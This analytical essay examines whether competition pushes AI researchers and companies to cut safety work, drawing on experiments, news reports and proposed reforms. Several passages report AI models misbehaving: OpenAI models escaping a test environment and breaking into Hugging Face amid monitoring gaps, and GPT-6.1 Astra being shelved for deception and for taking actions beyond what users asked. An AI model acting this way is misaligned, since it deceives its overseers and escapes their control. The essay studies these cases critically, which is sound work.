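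If the extra weeks reduced errors, deadlines would be part of the cause. Fear of being scooped would be part of the cause if the promise reduced errors. If authors used the extra weeks to start another paper, that would be evidence that counting publications matters. If neither change made a difference, money, training or the difficulty of the work would be more likely explanations.

The experiment would be large but possible. If 30% of papers normally contain a serious error and one of the changes reduced this to 20%, about 580 papers would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The same papers could be used to test both changes. ICLR and ICML together accepted more than 900 safety papers in 2026, which would be enough, although many authors might decline to take part. Rebuilding every experiment would be expensive, but an AI checker could look for errors in all the papers while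 people rebuilt the experiments from a random sample. Adding papers on other AI topics would show whether safety researchers respond to these pressures differently from other AI researchers.

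## Do AI companies cut safety testing to release first?

Companies are unlikely to let researchers randomise their release dates, so the evidence on whether they cut safety testing comes from a game in which people play rival developers, and from what journalists and the companies have disclosed about real releases.

### A release race as a game

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people recruited online to play as competing companies. In each round, both players choose at the same time between Safe development, which moves a player forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moves a player one and a half steps and has a higher immediate payoff. From the fifth round on, the game has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average.

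Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them. Losers face no setback, but a winner who has played Unsafe may suffer one and lose everything earned in the race. The chance is the share of rounds in which the winner played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The rules imply these average earnings, in points, for players who make the same choice in every round.

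| Player's choice | Rival always plays Safe | Rival always plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, at any maximum risk | 59 | 5 |
| Unsafe, maximum risk 10% | 109 | 61 |
| Unsafe, maximum risk 60% | 49 | 27 |
| Unsafe, maximum risk 90% | 12 | 7 |

When the maximum risk is 60%, a player does better by making the same choice as the rival. Two Safe players earn more than twice as much as two Unsafe ones, but a player who chooses Safe against an Unsafe rival earns almost nothing. The mathematical models of company races have the same problem, in which companies are better off when all are safe than when none are, but a company that is safe alone loses out.

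Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that players' appetite for risk, measured with a separate gambling task, would predict Unsafe play. Neither prediction held. After seeing the first results, they added a group with a 10% maximum risk, which behaved differently from the other two, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. Unsafe play was less common at 10% according to a figure caption, but more common according to the regressions and the discussion.

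They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. The clearest was that, among players who had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. In the form of regression they had planned in advance, this effect narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played Safe, each step a player was further behind raised their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. That result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out each player's first move (p = 0.113). Among players who had just played Unsafe, by contrast, the estimates suggest that those further ahead were more likely to play Unsafe again.

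A more basic limit, which Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge, is that they never varied the competition. Every player had one rival and the same prize to win, so the results cannot show how often people would have played Unsafe without a rival. Some would have done so anyway, because it paid more in every round.

A group of people who each played alone would have filled this gap. Suppose they were certain to receive the 100 points and got the same payments per round as someone facing a Safe rival. At a maximum risk of 60%, they would earn 109 points on average by always playing Safe and 49 by always playing Unsafe, so they would have no financial reason to take risks. The difference between their choices and those of paired players would measure the effect of having a rival. Tiokhin and Derex's tile game included a group without competitors, so it is better evidence about competition,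 although it had nothing to do with AI.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The seven models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33%. Most models kept to a few patterns of play, while people varied much more. In games with three to five players, Unsafe play did not rise consistently with the number of rivals, but Pham and colleagues do not regard this as a test of what adding a rival does.

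The models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the players' new positions after a move only 22% of the time. They did not report the same check for the seven models above. Even a model that understood the game perfectly would be a poor guide to how managers behave, because managers have investors, colleagues and a reputation to consider.

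### Shorter tests and late reports

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, compared with several months in the past. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. The newspaper's sources blamed competition. METR, which tested OpenAI's o3 model before its release, also said it had relatively little time.

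OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its process more efficient. That could be true, since a program can run overnight what once took a team weeks. The company may also have stopped looking for dangers that no automated test covers, such as those that took two months to find in GPT-4. The hours of expert testing, and a list of the tests that staff had planned and completed, would be much more informative than the number of days spent testing, which can't distinguish between these explanations.

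Finding out whether rivals were the cause would require these records for many releases. If a company planned 40 days of testing for each of 20 models, and cut this to 25 only when a competitor had just announced a new model, competition would be the likely reason. If testing time fell steadily as tools improved, whatever competitors did, efficiency would be more plausible. But constant competition could also shorten every plan from the start, so investigators would also need to see how managers chose the 40 days.

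Companies have also published safety reports late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a first short report about three weeks later. Google said that the March release was experimental and that it had already tested the model. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a separate safety report, saying that the model was not at the frontier of capability. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its report in August.

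These cases are weak evidence that companies cut corners in the tests themselves. Google's explanation implies that only the paperwork was late, and OpenAI's implies that the model was not dangerous enough to need a report. The dates on the test results would settle much of this. If managers had the results before the release, the company delayed telling the public, but if the results came afterwards, it released a model without knowing how dangerous it was.

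### Safeguards before release

Safeguards may be weakest before a new model is released, when a company's own staff and software use it. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) quotes Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, as saying that models inside the companies have not necessarily been through much safety testing, and that this may have contributed to some recent incidents.

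In the best-known case, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had deliberately left some safeguards off. According to its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, it did so to test the full extent of the models' cyber capabilities. This is a good reason, because testers can learn little about how well a model can attack if it refuses to try, but it does not explain why the barriers around the test failed.

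It also does not explain gaps in monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) discloses that the company had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run in which models used tools. After the incident, OpenAI required monitoring for all reinforcement learning in which its more capable models use tools, and for evaluations with tools. It estimates that this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

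A company without competitors might also hesitate to pay for those 200 chips. Competition gives it more reason to hesitate, because it could use them to train its next model or win customers instead. OpenAI's account points to a third explanation, that it underestimated the risk of the runs it left out. Internal proposals for wider monitoring, and managers' reasons for rejecting or postponing them, would show which of these mattered most.

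### Promises that depend on rivals

Many companies have written policies for dangerous models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the features they share, including commitments to halt development if a dangerous capability appears before the company has suitable protections. Some policies also cover what happens if a rival is less careful.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide which safeguards a model needs. Under the clause, OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic said in its 2024 policy that it might similarly lower its safeguards if a competitor passed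 a dangerous threshold without them, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk.

That reasoning works better for some dangers than others. A criminal who can already get help with a cyberattack from one model gains little from a second. But if two companies' models each had an independent 5% chance of escaping control and causing a disaster, the second would raise the total risk from 5% to almost 10%.

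The clauses are direct evidence that companies consider their rivals when they set safety rules, but not that any company has tested a model less as a result. OpenAI's conditions require it to disclose any use of its clause, so using it would be easier to detect than an unannounced cut in testing.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it revised its policy and dropped a commitment to stop training more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors were pushing ahead. In the policy, Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace.

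Anthropic also gave three other reasons: tests had proved too imprecise to show clearly when a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, governments had done less than it had hoped, and some of the strongest security measures were more than one company could achieve alone. The first reason would apply even to a company without rivals. Anthropic replaced the old commitment with a promise to report publicly and regularly on the risks of its models. It also said it would consider delaying development if it were leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

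Anthropic's revision is the clearest case here of a company saying that competition weakened a safety rule. But the company chose which reasons to give, and blaming competitors is more comfortable than admitting that a pause would cost money. The revision also changed a promise about the future, so it is not evidence that Anthropic shortened any test. Anthropic's internal forecasts from early 2026 would help clarify its motive. If they showed that a model due within months would probably have triggered the old commitment, it would be more likely that Anthropic revised the rule to release that model. If no such model was close, its stated argument about careless rivals would be easier to believe.

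### When OpenAI slowed down

OpenAI's handling of its Astra model in the second half of 2026 is the best evidence against the view that AI companies cut safety testing to release first. In early August, before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in the model. Its Preparedness Framework then required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that no leading company had publicly slowed a model for this reason before.

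OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release next, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research. In *Path to Astra*, the company concluded that GPT-6 Astra did reach the critical level, and said that it had delayed parts of the release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested protections. It still launched the model in early September. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) describes the company's pace that month as breakneck, with two more models following within weeks.

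OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave two reasons. The model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception, and it was willing to go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking with them. 吕 (2026), in *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级*, adds that the model had got worse on tests of both behaviours. Anthropic released a new model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, also on 28 September.

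OpenAI's managers cancelled a scheduled release after testers found a problem, even though a rival was launching a product at the time. If the company had cut the tests short, it might not have found the problem. This case is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the view that competition decides everything.

Safety may not have been OpenAI's only reason for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Customers who let a model operate their computers do not want it to lie about what it has done or use tools without permission, so the model may have been a bad product as well as an unsafe one. OpenAI was also short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by 11 September heavy use of Astra had led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company that cannot serve all its customers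 loses less by postponing another model. OpenAI was also already selling GPT-6 Astra, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Several internal records would help separate these motives. One is the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, and the date OpenAI set it. If OpenAI set the standard before the results came in, that would suggest it was following a rule. If it set the standard afterwards, the standard could have been a convenient justification. The scores of earlier models would show whether OpenAI had released others that were just as deceptive when it had more to lose by waiting. Its forecasts of computing capacity would show whether it could have served the new model in October.

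Such records may become more common. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day of the cancellation, argues that companies should have to document their safety case before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for each stage from research to release, including sandboxes, alignment tests and close monitoring. If outsiders knew when OpenAI finished training each model, they could test whether stricter requirements slow its releases by comparing the time between training and release for models from before and after August 2026. Release dates alone would not be enough, because chip shortages can also delay releases.

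OpenAI does not seem to think it can hold back alone for long. Siddiqui reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed with staff a voluntary pause that rival companies would join. In a later post, summarised in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company argues that a developer who waits alone can fall behind, and describes its own pause as a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI accepted that disadvantage at least once, but it is much less clear whether it would do so if it were further behind, or for six months instead of a few weeks.

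Investors can also create pressure for speed. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to go public at valuations of several trillion dollars and need ever better models to justify them. She cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that more than $7 trillion will go into expanding AI over five years. A company with no rivals would still owe its investors a return, though it could take longer to earn one. A coming share sale might also make managers more careful, because a serious accident just before it would be very expensive. Mills relies largely on what people in the industry told her, so her article shows that insiders feel this pressure but not how much testing it has prevented.

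### Racing for mathematical firsts

AI companies sometimes compete for scientific credit as well as sales. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each earned a gold-medal score, 35 points out of 42, on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school pupils. OpenAI announced its result first, on 19 July, after three former medallists had graded the proofs. Google DeepMind waited two more days and announced a score from the contest's own graders. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said the company had respected the organisers' request to let independent experts verify the results first. OpenAI said the organisers had asked it only to wait for the closing ceremony.

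The company that used outside graders therefore announced its result second, just as a scientist can be scooped while finishing her checks. But the faster grading did little obvious harm. OpenAI published its proofs, so any mathematician could check them, and an overestimated score would have embarrassed the company without endangering anyone.

A worse case followed in October 2025, when Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote on social media that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had actually found solutions that others had already published. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems as open, explained that "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution, and Weil deleted the post. A short conversation with Bloom would have prevented the mistake. Weil may have skipped it because he wanted to be first,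 or he may have misunderstood the website.

In February 2026 a group of mathematicians published First Proof, a set of ten research problems, and kept their own solutions secret for about a week. OpenAI released its attempts and said six were probably correct, then withdrew one of the six after mathematicians examined it. OpenAI was hurrying partly to meet the mathematicians' deadline, which would have applied even if no other company had tried the problems. It had at least described its confidence as provisional, and outside experts found the error quickly.

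The public record shows only that companies care about coming first in mathematics and have sometimes announced results before outside experts had examined them. Staff messages from the days before each of these announcements would show whether anyone had proposed another check, and whether the company skipped it for fear that a rival would announce first.

Checking proofs has since become part of the competition. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Its AI agents finished in 24 days and found mostly minor errors in the published arguments. In December, Anthropic announced that one of its models had settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. According to the blog *Matemáticas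 y sus fronteras*, Anthropic's researchers had confirmed the argument, and a formal version had passed computer proof checkers.

A mathematician who doubts a machine-checked proof can run the checker again, so a company gains little by announcing a false proof and loses little time verifying a correct one. Safety testers can show that a model deceived them in a particular test, as OpenAI's testers did with GPT-6.1 Astra, but no program can certify that a model will never deceive anyone, and each further week of testing may still find a problem.

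## Would different rewards produce more careful work?

People are more likely to spend another week testing, which may find a fault, if they won't lose credit or customers by doing so. Reformers have proposed many ways to arrange this, but each is designed for a particular cause of careless work and will do little if the cause is something else. Protecting scooped researchers, for example, won't help a student who hurries because she needs a third paper to get a job.

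### More credit for coming second

If fear of a rival makes researchers stop too early, they should work longer when second place is worth more. In the example based on Hill and Stein's model, quality rose by about a third when the runner-up got nearly as much credit as the winner.

Some journals have tried to reduce the penalty for being scooped. In 2018 the editors of *PLOS Biology* announced in *The Importance of Being Second* that they would consider a scooped paper if it was submitted within six months of the rival paper's publication. NeurIPS's protection covers a shorter period, about nine weeks.

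Journal policies that protect scooped papers address the right part of the penalty, since most of the citation loss in structural biology came from editors' and reviewers' decisions. But one journal's policy does not help a scientist who hopes to publish in *Science*, and it can reduce haste only if she knows about it while still working. An inexpensive trial could tell a random half of a group of scientists that the penalty for being scooped is far smaller than most of them expect, then compare how long the two halves spend on their next projects.

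Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan (2021) examined this kind of reform with a simulation in *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help*. Each simulated scientist has a typical sample size, the number of observations in a study. Larger samples give more reliable results but take longer to collect, so a rival may publish first. Successful scientists pass on their sample sizes to newcomers. When publishing first brought large rewards, samples shrank over the generations. They shrank less when later results on the same question earned more credit, and when each study took a long time to set up.

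The second finding is surprising because reformers usually want to make research easier to start. In a hypothetical example, a scientist collects one observation a day.

| Time to set up a study | Study with 20 observations | Study with 100 observations | Small studies in the time of one large one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 30 days | 110 days | 3.7 |
| 200 days | 220 days | 300 days | 1.4 |

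When studies are quick to set up, a scientist can publish almost four times as many small ones as large ones, but cutting the sample saves a much smaller share of the time if each study takes 200 days to set up. The small study still finishes 80 days earlier, so in this example a long set-up weakens the incentive to cut the sample more for a scientist trying to publish often than for one trying to win a particular race.

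AI tools that write experimental code do the opposite by making studies cheaper to start. Tiokhin and colleagues warn that faster journal decisions may also encourage worse research unless other reforms accompany them. But high start-up costs shut out people with little money. The best start-up requirements would improve the study itself, such as having to write a plan and get it reviewed before collecting data.

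In the simulation, the popular reform of rewarding negative results made samples smaller when the rewards were large, because a scientist can quickly get a negative result from a study too small to detect anything. If journals publish negative results, groups that produce false positives lose their advantage, but editors would also need to check whether each study was large enough to have found an effect.

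### Limits on submissions

A cap on submissions makes sense if people write careless papers because they gain from having more of them. On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026), its organisers called the limit a stopgap response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. They then rose to 42,152 in October, as *Times Higher Education* reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (November 2026).

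One month of data is a weak test of the cap. Doubling in two years means average growth of about 2.9% a month, which would have taken October's total to about 41,500. Allowing for October's extra day compared with September raises that forecast to about 42,900. The actual total lies between the two, so the cap may have prevented several hundred papers or none. ICLR's deadline in late September adds to the uncertainty because it left many authors with new papers to post. Even a clear fall in submissions would not show that the remaining work was done more carefully.

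A limit of two papers a month would probably have a small effect, because it still allows 24 a year, far more than most researchers write. Li and colleagues found that growth in the number of authors explained nearly all the growth in AI preprints, and a limit on each person wouldn't slow that growth in authors. Members of a team could also take turns submitting to stay under it.

Shaochen Zhong makes a related argument about conferences in *Position*, a 2026 paper on improving machine learning reviewing. He suspects that under a strict cap on submissions per author, teams would remove minor contributors' names and submit the same papers, though he admits he has no direct evidence of this. The most prolific author at ICLR 2025 appeared on 42 submissions, but nobody was first author of more than seven. The author ranked hundredth by total submissions appeared on 14, while the author ranked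 hundredth by first-author submissions had three.

Caps also treat careful and careless authors alike. A professor with ten students may finish three well-checked papers in a month and have to delay one, while someone who posts one fabricated paper a month stays within the limit. arXiv could test whether its cap helps by exempting a random half of the people who used to exceed it and comparing serious errors per paper in the two groups. The comparison should include every paper that lists one of these people as an author, even if someone else submitted it.

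A limit that affected nearly everyone would do more to change who gets jobs. In the earlier example, a careful laboratory had 125 positive results to publish and a hurried one had 340. If each could publish only 100, a committee that counts papers would see no difference between them. Employers could get much the same effect without restricting publication by asking each applicant for three papers and reading them. That would take more of the committee's time, which is presumably why committees count papers instead.

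### Rewards for better reviewing

Authors have less reason to do a check if reviewers won't notice that it is missing. On the earlier estimate, four reviewers have a 23% chance of noticing a typical missing check. Adding a fifth reviewer would raise that to 28%, while making each of the four twice as likely to notice would raise it to 42%. More effort from the existing reviewers would help more than another reviewer.

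Zhong proposes to reward that effort with "OpenReview Points", named after the website that many AI conferences use for reviewing. An ordinary review would earn one point, an emergency review two, and recognition as an outstanding reviewer three more. Reviewers could use five points to decline an assignment or 100 to get free registration, and an author with a disputed paper could use 50 to get an extra expert reviewer. Somebody who wrote 15 ordinary reviews a year would need almost seven years to earn free registration, so the rewards that require fewer points would have to motivate reviewers most.

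Conferences have so far relied more on punishment than on rewards. In 2025 the computer-vision conference CVPR rejected 19 papers that it would otherwise have accepted, because their authors included highly irresponsible reviewers. Zhong thinks a penalty this harsh suits only flagrant cases, such as abandoning reviews altogether, and that organisers could add or deduct points for smaller things.

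It is easier to award points for the number of reviews than for their quality. If most points came from finishing reviews, people might write more of them with less thought. A conference could test the scheme by offering points to a random half of its reviewers, planting errors in some papers with the authors' permission, and comparing how many errors each half found.

*Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (Tang, Handfield and Garcia, 2026) describes a lottery that authors can choose to enter, which rejects some of their papers at random before review. The journal or conference still publishes the same number of papers, but reviewers have fewer to read and judge them more accurately.

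If the lottery rejects one paper in ten, a weak paper's chance of acceptance might fall from 2% to 1.8%, and a strong one's from 80% to 72%, before counting any improvement in reviewing. Researchers with weak papers give up little, so they are the ones who enter. How many enter depends on how much they care about the quality of everything published, compared with their own success. If they give their own success 90% of the weight, the lottery achieves almost none of the improvement that a planner could, but if they give it 10%, the lottery achieves more than 80%.

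These results rest on a strong assumption about workload. When a fraction w of the papers goes to review, random error in reviewers' scores falls to

w^β

of its previous level. Tang and colleagues mostly set β to 8, so removing 10% of the papers cuts the error by 57%. If β were 1, it would fall by only 10%, and the lottery could do more harm than good by rejecting strong papers. They find some support for the formula in ICLR's scores, but Huang's estimates from the same conference showed no reliable rise in disagreement as submissions grew.

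Authors in the model also know exactly how good their papers are and cannot improve them. The lottery might therefore help reviewers select careful work, but the model cannot show whether anyone would work more carefully. Tang and colleagues present the lottery as a thought experiment, not a policy.

### Paying people to test safety claims

Reviewers seldom repeat an experiment, so errors in safety research may survive even a good review. Navaie suggests that funders set aside 5% to 10% of their safety-research budgets for teams that try to refute prominent claims. If a funder spent $20 million a year on safety research and each test cost $50,000 (both figures are invented), this would pay for 20 to 40 tests a year, equal to about 2% to 4% of the number of safety papers that ICLR and ICML accepted in 2026.

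So few tests would probably not deter careless researchers. In Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, effort collapsed even with frequent replication and heavy penalties. Replication teams are more useful for finding mistakes before companies rely on the results. The earlier example of a faulty safeguard showed how important it is to expose a fault quickly, and a paid team could immediately start testing the claims that companies were about to use.

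Funders would have to pay the same for a completed test whatever it showed, because a team that earned more for refuting a claim would have a reason to repeat the experiment badly.

Conferences could also require authors to make their work easier to check. Navaie would go further than NeurIPS's checklist and require important safety claims to come with full replication packages and reports from independent teams that had tried to refute the claims before a paper could be accepted. Reviewers can easily see whether authors have released their code, but they would find it much harder to judge whether an independent team had seriously tried to find faults. Authors would also have to pay for the independent test or find someone willing to do it.

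These requirements belong to a wider code of practice for safety researchers. Its eight principles are as follows.

| Principle | What researchers would do |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Register their plans in advance and release code, data and models unless doing so is dangerous |
| Integrity | Report failures as well as successes, and disclose funding and conflicts of interest |
| Proportionate claims | Claim no more than the evidence supports |
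| Verification | Have at least one independent team try to refute any major safety claim |
| Care of data and models | Keep them documented and available for later studies |
| Organised scepticism | Publish critics' reports alongside the paper and reward people who find flaws |
| Accounting for uncertainty | Keep an up-to-date record of what they do not know |
| Clear reasoning | Label speculation as such and look for sources of bias |

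A research group that adopted the code before its rivals would fall behind them. Suppose every group publishes three papers a year, and the code's extra work would reduce that to two. A group that adopted it alone would lose a third of its output, and its rivals would have more time to scoop it. If every group adopted the code, they would all publish two papers and none would fall behind. Navaie therefore wants conferences or funders to impose the code, or governments to write it into regulations and the rules for public purchasing.

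He also expects some people to fake compliance. His remedies include random checks of the code and data that authors release, and a lottery to choose which major claims an independent team will test. Authors could not avoid these checks by presenting only their best work. If each paper had a 5% chance of being checked, a group with four papers a year would have about a 19% chance of at least one check. Even so, a rich company could produce convincing paperwork without doing much of the work it describes, while a small university group might be unable to afford that work. Navaie suggests giving such groups computing time and technical help.

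The evidence so far shows only that people can score papers against the code. Navaie's team scored eight influential papers, and a second person scored three of them with similar results. According to the text, independent verification scored near zero in every group of papers, but the table shows average scores of 0.75 or 1 out of 2 for three of the four groups. Nobody yet knows whether higher-scoring papers are more reliable.

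Navaie proposes a trial in which a conference, funder or laboratory applies the code to one group of projects and compares them with a control group. The trial would be more informative if some projects had no chance of an independent test and others had a 20% chance, and if researchers knew their chance from the start. Fewer errors in the 20% group's original submissions would show that the prospect of a test makes people more careful. If the submissions were equally faulty, the tests might still be worth paying for, but only to correct mistakes. The assessors should count errors rather than rely on scores against the code, because researchers can raise their scores without improving the work. They should also record who drops out, in case the extra work drives away newcomers.

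### Agreements between AI companies

A company that tests for longer than its competitors may lose customers, so reformers want rules that cover every company. In a July 2026 essay, Demis Hassabis proposed an American standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers and investment firms. According to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), the essay prompted talks between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about a body that would test advanced models before release. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the companies were working on it (*OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, The Straits Times, 2026).

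The companies had first wanted federal oversight. By late September they reportedly planned to run the body themselves and call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to people familiar with the plan (The Information, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*). Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). If Meta stayed out, the members would still face a competitor that did not have to follow their rules.

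Meta did join a different agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its head signed it on 29 September with President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and have an outside auditor check it too. An independent committee of the company's board should oversee all this and make sure staff fix any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

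The Accord is voluntary and carries no penalties. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding", while Dario Amodei called it only "a start".

The original text gave no dates, but the companies agreed on some with officials on 3 December, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company should have an internal team and an outside auditor, and should announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls should follow by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by then, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

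Gan applied his model of racing companies to the Accord and concluded that the Accord would not slow the companies down, because each would gain as much as before from getting ahead. Audits could still reduce the danger by making companies do more or better safety work, but the companies would again respond to the lower danger by speeding up. If safety research became 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% at the old pace, but only to 66% once the companies had sped up.

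Gan's conclusion may be too pessimistic about audits. His model does not include monitoring, or a board that delays a release until engineers fix what an auditor found. An audit that could delay a release would slow a company down exactly when its AI model was dangerous. The Accord calls for problems to be fixed, but it does not require companies to publish the auditors' findings, so outsiders may never learn whether the problems were fixed.

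Auditors may also lack independence, since each company hires its own. An auditor who delays a profitable release may not get the next contract. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors, although her own company sells this kind of assessment. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights organisation, told Rubio-Licht that outside testing could become a "checkbox exercise" unless companies had to correct the faults it found. Elon Musk has suggested that companies test one another's models. Competitors would have a strong reason to look for faults, as rival scientists do, but also a reason to exaggerate them.

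Shared standards may protect the companies that write them. An audit that cost $10 million a year would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company earning $10 billion and 20% for one earning $50 million. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, points out that large American companies are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models with downloadable weights threaten their business. The rules could still be useful even if these companies benefit from them. In Gan's model, a race with fewer companies is less dangerous, so standards that keep out competitors could make AI safer but also raise prices for customers. Basing requirements on how dangerous a model is, rather than on which company made it, would reduce that price increase.

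Regular meetings between competitors may also break competition law. Gan thinks regulators should distinguish agreements on safety or the pace of research from agreements on prices, but he does not claim that an exemption would be harmless.

Six companies are too few for a trial that assigns some to the Accord and others to a control group, but they release many models. For each release, a lottery could decide whether auditors repeated the company's safety tests in full or only read its report. If auditors found serious faults in eight of the 20 models they tested but only one of the 20 whose reports they read, reading reports would not be enough. To check the auditors, a government institute could give them models with planted faults. If companies knew that any release might be tested in full, and auditors still reliably found planted faults but found fewer real ones over time, the agreement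 would probably be making companies more careful before release.
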